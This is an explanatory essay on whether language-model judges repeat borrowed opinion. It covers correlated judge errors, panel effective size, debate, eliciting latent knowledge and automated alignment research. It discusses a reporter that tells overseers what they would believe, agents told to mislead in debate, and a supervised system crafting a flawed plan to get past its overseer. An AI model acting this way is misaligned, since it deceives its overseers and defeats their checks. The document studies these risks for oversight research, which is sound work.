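The damage to arithmetic was oddly specific. On a word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model had memorized sums or whether exact calculation needs parts of the weights that few other tasks use. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) later stopped recitation in a set of test models with almost no loss of mathematical accuracy, so removing memorized text does not have to damage arithmetic.

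If the edit were applied to a model that reviews novels, a verdict that survived could still be repeated opinion, because the edit affected common facts much less than rare ones. Accuracy on the largest city in a country changed by only a few points, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78 percent. The reputation of a classic is a very common fact, so a model might lose the quotations from *Hamlet* and keep the opinion that it is a masterpiece.

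Recall and reasoning also overlap inside the model. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small models on addition problems and relational puzzles, some with wrong answers. The models memorized the wrong answers but still used their general method for such problems when producing them. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) studied questions that need an intermediate fact and identified 54 *attention heads*, components that move information between words, that had a noticeable effect. Of these, 31 contributed to both the intermediate fact and the final answer. Recalling an opinion may similarly involve many of the components that the model uses to assess a text.

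### What would one measure for a verdict?

No published study seems to have used these methods to test whether an evaluative verdict comes from remembered opinion. The closest work concerns other biases in LLM judges. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) looks for a direction along which a judge's bias concentrates and manipulates it. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) examines whether judges that give a wrong verdict still contain the information needed for the right one.

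Mukherjee and Sitaram's main test used pairs of answers in which the better-looking one is worse. The verdicts of 50 judges agreed with human labels only 45.6 percent of the time. They then trained a *probe*, a small classifier, to predict the human label from a judge's activations. It was right 84.6 percent of the time, but much of this came from surface features, since always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9 percent. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe still scored 68.6 percent, compared with 50.7 percent when they trained it on shuffled labels. The probe's advantage disappeared on two tasks in which the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric.

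A model that scores a famous author's bad story could have a similar gap between its own assessment and its verdict. Its activations might encode that the ending contradicts the plot, even though its score is based on the author's reputation. The model would then be repeating other people's opinion despite having the information to form its own.

Mukherjee and Sitaram warn against inferring too much from a probe. A probe can show that information is present in a judge's activations. Editing the activations, as they did for 41 judges, can show that the activations influence the verdict. Neither method shows that the judge used that particular information to reach its verdict. This matters for famous books because a model that recognizes *Beloved* will almost certainly have the novel's reputation somewhere in its activations, whether or not the reputation affects the score.

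To look for that effect, a tester could extend the earlier experiment with invented reviews to a few hundred unpublished stories. The tester would randomly assign each story to praise or criticism, then train one open-weight model on all the reviews. The model would then score a strong and a weak version of every story, and the tester would record its activations just before it gives each score. The difference between the average activations on praised and criticized stories would be a candidate "reputation direction". Random assignment should roughly balance vocabulary and quality between the two groups, which avoids the problem Nabi found.

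Using stories left out of the calculation, the tester would remove this direction and measure two effects before and after (the figures are invented):

| | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Praised minus criticized stories | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Strong minus weak versions | 3.0 | 2.9 |

This result would mean that the direction carries most of the reviews' influence and little of the model's response to the writing. If the second effect also fell to 0.5, the edit would have damaged the model's judgment in general. Removing a random direction of the same size should not change either figure much.

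The tester could then remove the direction while the model scores published books. If scores fell sharply for famous novels but changed little for unpublished stories of similar quality, that would suggest reputation had raised the novels' scores. If the novels' scores didn't fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model may store opinions learned from decades of criticism differently from opinions learned from a few thousand invented reviews.

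## What happens when models with secondhand views oversee other models?

Developers already use models to check work that people lack the time or skill to check themselves. Methods for doing this reliably are called *scalable oversight*. They should work even when the AI system is more capable than its evaluator, which is how *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the problem.

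Developers can use a model's judgment at several points in overseeing other models. An LLM judge may pick the better of two answers, and the developer then trains another model to give more answers like the one picked. A critic model may point out flaws in a program before a person approves it. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. A model may also assess research on AI safety, such as a plan for controlling a more capable successor.

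If a model used to judge training examples repeats common opinion, the model being trained will learn to produce what people already approve of. Developers often try to make judging more reliable by using several judges and keeping an example only if enough of them agree. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out that this assumes the judges make their mistakes independently.

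### What a second judge adds

Suppose a safety plan is as likely to work as not, and public opinion about such plans is right 70 percent of the time, for good plans and bad ones alike. If public opinion favors the plan, the probability that it works is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.70.

Now a model favors the plan too. If the model is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the public's, the probability rises to

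(0.7 × 0.7) / (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.84.

If the model only repeats public opinion, the probability stays at 0.70, as it does with the guru's follower in Goldman's argument.

A model might also copy public opinion half of the time and judge for itself the other half. Its agreement would raise the probability only to about 0.75. If it rejected the plan, the probability would fall to 0.50, the same as if a fully independent judge had rejected it, because this model disagrees with public opinion only when it judges for itself. Copying therefore makes the model's agreement less informative, and it also means the model disagrees less often.

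Copying public opinion harms oversight mainly by making the overseer disagree less often, since an overseer's main job is to catch bad work that others have approved. When public opinion wrongly favors a plan, the independent judge objects 70 percent of the time, the half-copier objects 35 percent of the time, and the full copier never objects.

### How many judges is a panel of ten?

With more than two judges, it helps to ask how many independent judges would carry as much information. Let r be the average correlation between two judges' errors, with an error counted as 1 and a correct verdict as 0. If σ² is the variance of one judge's errors, the variance of the average over N judges is

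(σ² / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

The average over n independent judges has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of judges,

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

Ten judges with r = 0.6 count as 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

The formula measures how much information the judges' average contains, but a panel with a higher effective number can still be less accurate. The formula also depends only on pairs of judges. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs can't determine how often every judge is wrong at once. That rate matters most if the judges are supposed to catch one another's mistakes.

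An invented example with two panels of three judges shows why. In both panels, each judge is wrong half the time, and no two judges have correlated errors. The number of judges who are wrong is always one or three in the first panel, and always zero or two in the second. The formula gives three effective judges for both panels, but all three judges are wrong together a quarter of the time in the first panel and never in the second.

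Chen found such a gap in practice. All 67 models in the study failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, so no vote among them can get those 17 right. That is about 5 percent of the problems, compared with the roughly 2 percent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. But some of these failures may be mistakes in the answer key, like the ones experts found in their own physics solutions.

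### When models are wrong together

Several studies have measured r for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shops. Hossain and colleagues asked five small open models, under two prompts each, which of two answers was better, and then asked three frontier models.

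*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho et al., 2026) had ten agents bet on which of two answers was true. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions.

| Judges | Error correlation r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B (Begin and colleagues) | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| Ten agents at the correlation between different small models (Begin and colleagues) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
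| Nine models from seven developers (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

These effective numbers are all far below the actual number of judges. When Kohli's nine judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. Human annotators had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 on Kohli's three datasets, about twice the models'.

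A vote often fails to beat the best single model. Kohli's panel scored 72.0 percent on one dataset, against 71.8 for the best judge, and scored 6.5 points below the best judge on another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, and the best model was right 90.5 percent of the time. Yet for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found no group of models that beat the best one at programming. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, did better than each of its members, despite counting as only 2.6 judges.

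*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. This is weaker evidence of shared opinions than it looks, because the paper defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters give unrelated random answers that average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, although they share no opinions. It would be better to correlate the models' departures from the crowd's forecast.

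Shared errors also don't show that the models are repeating anyone. Two judges may apply the same flawed standard, or both may choose a wrong option that would attract most people. In the Colombian study, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, which could come from a widespread misconception or from a wrong option written to be tempting. A tester could distinguish these by looking up what people commonly say about each question. If models are repeating common opinion, they should make the same mistakes mainly where that opinion is wrong, and much less on equally hard questions that nobody has written about.

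### Do stronger models share more of their errors?

Two large studies from 2025 found that language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

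Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree more often simply by being right. It is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Among 130 models, κ was higher in the more capable groups.

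The newest evidence points the same way, but errors in the labels could explain much of it. Hossain's three frontier judges matched the reference labels about 92 percent of the time. That is also the match rate we would expect if 4 percent of the labels were wrong and each judge independently picked the truly better answer 96 percent of the time. In that case, the judges' apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.46, not far below the measured 0.56, because all three would usually disagree with the wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues flipped some labels at random and found that this barely changed the correlation. But they report this check for the small open models, which make so many errors that a few bad labels have little effect on the correlation. Having experts recheck the items where all three frontier judges disagreed with the label would show how much of the correlation comes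 from the judges' own errors.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a counterexample. The two best models, Claude and Gemini, had almost unrelated error patterns (r = 0.12), while the weaker models had very similar ones (r = 0.90).

Even if the trend is real, two strong judges are still both wrong less often than two weak ones. From Hossain's figures, two of the small models judging pairs would both be wrong on about 16 percent of items, and two of the three frontier judges on about 5 percent. But a second frontier judge is less useful for catching the first one's mistakes, because it shares about 60 percent of them, compared with about 47 percent in the weaker pair.

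Researchers disagree about the cause of the trend. Begin and colleagues attribute it to *preference optimization*, which trains a model to favor the answers that raters preferred. In one family of models, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 at 70 billion. However, these figures compare copies of the same model, whose errors would be perfectly correlated if it gave the same answer every time. Lowering the randomness of the model's word choice had a similar effect. Hossain's team compared judges built on three different models, before and after a related kind of training, and the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The two results are compatible if this training makes each model more consistent without making different models more alike.

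A developer can make a panel less redundant by mixing different kinds of model. In Hossain's study, adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the vote from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. The three frontier judges from different companies were still more accurate on their own, at 93.3 percent.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to choose panel members without an answer key. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' writing had in common. Among 38 models, after subtracting the shared errors expected by chance, the pairs whose writing differed most shared about half as many errors as the most similar pairs. The relationship held after they accounted for capability and similarity of meaning,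 but it was modest (rank correlation −0.22).

### When a judge trains another model

A judge without an answer key compares a model's answer with the one it would give. Kim and colleagues explain that such a judge accepts mistakes it shares with the model and rejects correct answers that differ from its own wrong ones. In their data, judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. An overseer supervising a more capable system would reject correct answers more often, and training on its verdicts would teach the system to withhold them.

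Goel and colleagues found that judges favor models that make mistakes similar to their own, which extends the self-preference described earlier to closely related models. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71 percent of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent.

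A strong model can still improve by training on a weaker model's verdicts. In *weak-to-strong* training, a developer trains a strong model on answers written by a weak one, hoping that the strong model will outperform its teacher. Goel's team tried this with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The strong models began at 75.1 percent accuracy, their teachers scored 79.2 percent, and the trained students reached 82.5 percent. The students gained more on tasks where they and their teachers had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain weakened from r = −0.85 to r = −0.35 once the team allowed for the gap in accuracy. A student presumably gains less from a teacher whose opinions come from the same text as its own.

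Debate is meant to help a weak judge by giving it reasons to examine instead of another opinion to count. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested this on ten scientific and technological discoveries, chosen so that neither the human nor the model judges would already know the answer. Debate moved the human judges toward the truth, and those who had been unsure benefited most. The weaker models showed no comparable gain in most settings, and the effect on them ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favorable to debate, so the result may depend on the judge and the task.

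A debate among many agents can also spread a bad opinion. In Begin's experiments, debating agents were right 74 percent of the time when one in ten had instructions to mislead, but only 44 percent of the time when nine in ten did.

### Reporting what people would believe

An older worry about oversight is that a model may contain the information that something is wrong and still give people the answer they would have reached themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of these actions may let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The system has to represent the tampering somewhere to predict the video correctly,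 but people can't see the tampering in the video.

The developers therefore add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases in which people know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* finds what the system has inferred about the diamond and translates it into terms people understand. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and gives that as its answer.

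In the training cases, people are right, so the two reporters give identical answers and get identical scores. They differ only when the camera has been fooled, which is when people need the reporter. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training favors the human simulator, since it copies the mistakes.

A human simulator is similar to a model that repeats secondhand verdicts, but it can also judge a case that nobody has discussed, because it predicts what people would think of the evidence they can see. Suppose a model reviews a new paper and notices that the data are too regular to be real, which most referees would miss. If it is a human simulator, it will still call the paper sound. An ordinary counterfactual edit would not expose it, because its verdict would change if the tester added an obvious error. To catch it, the tester needs an error that people tend to overlook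 but the model can find. The tester could reward the model for each error it finds in the paper, then ask it in a fresh session whether the paper is sound. If the model finds the error in the first session but recommends the paper in the second, it may be telling readers what they would expect to hear, or it may have read less carefully the second time.

Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a hypothetical exchange in which someone asks such a model for a superintelligent insight and it answers, "All problems are caused by your outgroup". The listener is delighted, and a rater who felt the same would reward the answer.

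One of many proposed training methods for favoring the direct translator is to reward answers that vary more with the system's internal state, since a human simulator's answers depend only on what people can see. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which the reporter uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among stories that a person would find plausible. Its answers would vary with the internal state but would not be honest.

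Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) have since proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training method that relies only on feedback about a model's behavior can guarantee an honest model, even if the feedback is always correct. As in the vault example, an honest model and a model that predicts the evaluator's marks can both earn full reward throughout training, so rewards can't separate them. The theorem doesn't establish how often training produces an honest model in practice, and it doesn't cover methods that look inside the model.

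Some evidence about current models is more encouraging. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred what a model believed about a case from many different responses, then tested how well a single stated probability could replace those responses. For the best models, the stated probability accounted for more than 90 percent of the responses' predictive power, so capable models mostly act in line with the probabilities they state. But an equally consistent human simulator would get the same result, because all the responses are things the model says or chooses.

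*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a method that uses evaluators of varying quality in training and tells the model how good the current one is. In deployment, the model is asked for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This might work if models have learned what separates careful evaluators from careless ones. But the training contains no ideal evaluator, so the model might instead produce what people imagine an ideal evaluator would like.

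### Safety research without feedback

All the error correlations above come from questions with known answers. In an essay on automating alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend), Carlsmith explains why some of the most important questions have no known answers.

He distinguishes two kinds of alignment research. *Empirical* research resembles ordinary science. A team might try to reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks, then run more experiments to see whether its explanation holds up. *Conceptual* research covers questions such as how a future system might escape control, what an agent is, and whether a safety plan makes sense as a whole. People can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing, at least until they have to rely on it. The boundary moves over time, and researchers can now test some ideas about deceptive AI that were once only theoretical.

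Carlsmith thinks people have a strong record of evaluating work in ordinary science and a weak one in philosophy, futurism and politics, where disagreement persists. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good. A developer who wanted a model to match the best human experts would first have to decide who those experts are.

A secondhand verdict is hardest to detect in this kind of work. A model asked whether a safety plan is promising may repeat the prevailing view in a fairly small body of papers and forum posts, and no later experiment corrects it. If ten judges all approve the plan, nobody can calculate r, because nobody knows which of them are wrong.

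People can still examine where a verdict came from. Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work from evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that researchers do both with human colleagues, though they usually have reason to think those colleagues are trying to do good work. Label swaps and counterfactual edits provide evidence about the process, and a tester can use them without knowing whether a safety plan would work. The tester can swap the author's name on the argument for the plan, or remove a step its conclusion depends on, and see whether the verdict changes.

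Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developers can automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to find better ways to evaluate conceptual work. He expects building a safe superintelligence to require more conceptual research, but thinks a system that can match top human researchers may not require major conceptual advances. Models struggled to pick out the key findings in Epoch AI's test of research work, which suggests that even the empirical part will need good judgment.

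### Does it matter where a model starts?

Supporters of handing alignment research over to AI reply that what matters is how a model changes its mind when it meets new evidence. Its present opinions may well be borrowed, they say, but so are those of most people who enter a field. If the model responds to evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable people, and isn't secretly working against its developers, they expect that letting it work for a long time would turn out about as well as giving those people more time.

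Simple arithmetic supports this where evidence is strong, because the model's starting point soon stops mattering. Suppose a model has absorbed a false opinion and gives it a probability of 70 percent. Three independent experiments then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the opinion is false than if it is true. The odds that the opinion is true fall from 7:3 to 7:24, and the probability falls to about 23 percent.

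Arguments in conceptual research are usually weaker than that. If each one is only 1.05 times as likely to come up when the opinion is false as when it is true, the model needs 18 of them before its confidence in the opinion falls below 50 percent. It also has to judge how strong each argument is, and here it may rely on the same borrowed opinions. A model that has learned to regard a school of thought as naive may judge its arguments weak, however many it reads. It would then appear to update carefully but never change its opinion.

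Critics of the handover similarly object that developers can check how a model updates on problems with known answers, but need it to update well on problems without them. Developers therefore have to explain why updating well on the first kind of problem should lead to updating well on the second. The theorem by Friedl and colleagues adds to this concern, because a model could learn to update in the way its evaluators find reasonable.

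The reply can be partly tested. A tester could take an experiment that finished after the model's knowledge cutoff, reveal the results one at a time, and ask the model for a probability after each. Half of the sequences would contain the real results and half invented results pointing the other way. A model that judges the evidence should reach opposite conclusions from the real and invented results. For conceptual work, the tester could use old disputes that experiments later resolved, with a model whose training text ends before the resolution. The tester would then check whether good arguments move the model in the right direction before it sees the data.

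### When a borrowed verdict is enough

Much of oversight only requires applying known standards to new work, such as noticing that a program deletes its own tests or that an agent lied about what it did. The overseer's verdict isn't secondhand just because it learned the standard from others, as the student learned about control groups from a textbook.

Adopting someone else's answer to a particular question can also be a model's best option. In Spiro's study, the human crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 (lower is better) and the three models scored between 0.161 and 0.183, so any of them would have done better by copying the crowd. Carlsmith's account of ordinary science also supports adopting experts' answers where the experts have had plenty of chances to find their mistakes.

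An independent judge can be worth adding even if it is less accurate than expert consensus, as long as people use its disagreements to decide what to check. Suppose the consensus is right about 90 percent of safety plans, and an independent model is right about 70 percent. When the two disagree, the consensus is right 79 percent of the time, so the model should never overrule it. But out of 100 plans, the model would disagree with the consensus on 34, including 7 of the 10 that the consensus gets wrong. People could then examine 34 plans closely instead of 100. A model that repeated the consensus would be more accurate than this one but would flag no plans.

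The consensus may also become less reliable once a capable system has a reason to exploit it. The supervised system has usually learned from similar text to its overseer, so it can predict which plans the overseer will approve. To get a bad plan approved, it could write one that meets every familiar standard but has a flaw the literature has never covered. An overseer whose judgments only repeat what people have said about safety plans would approve it.
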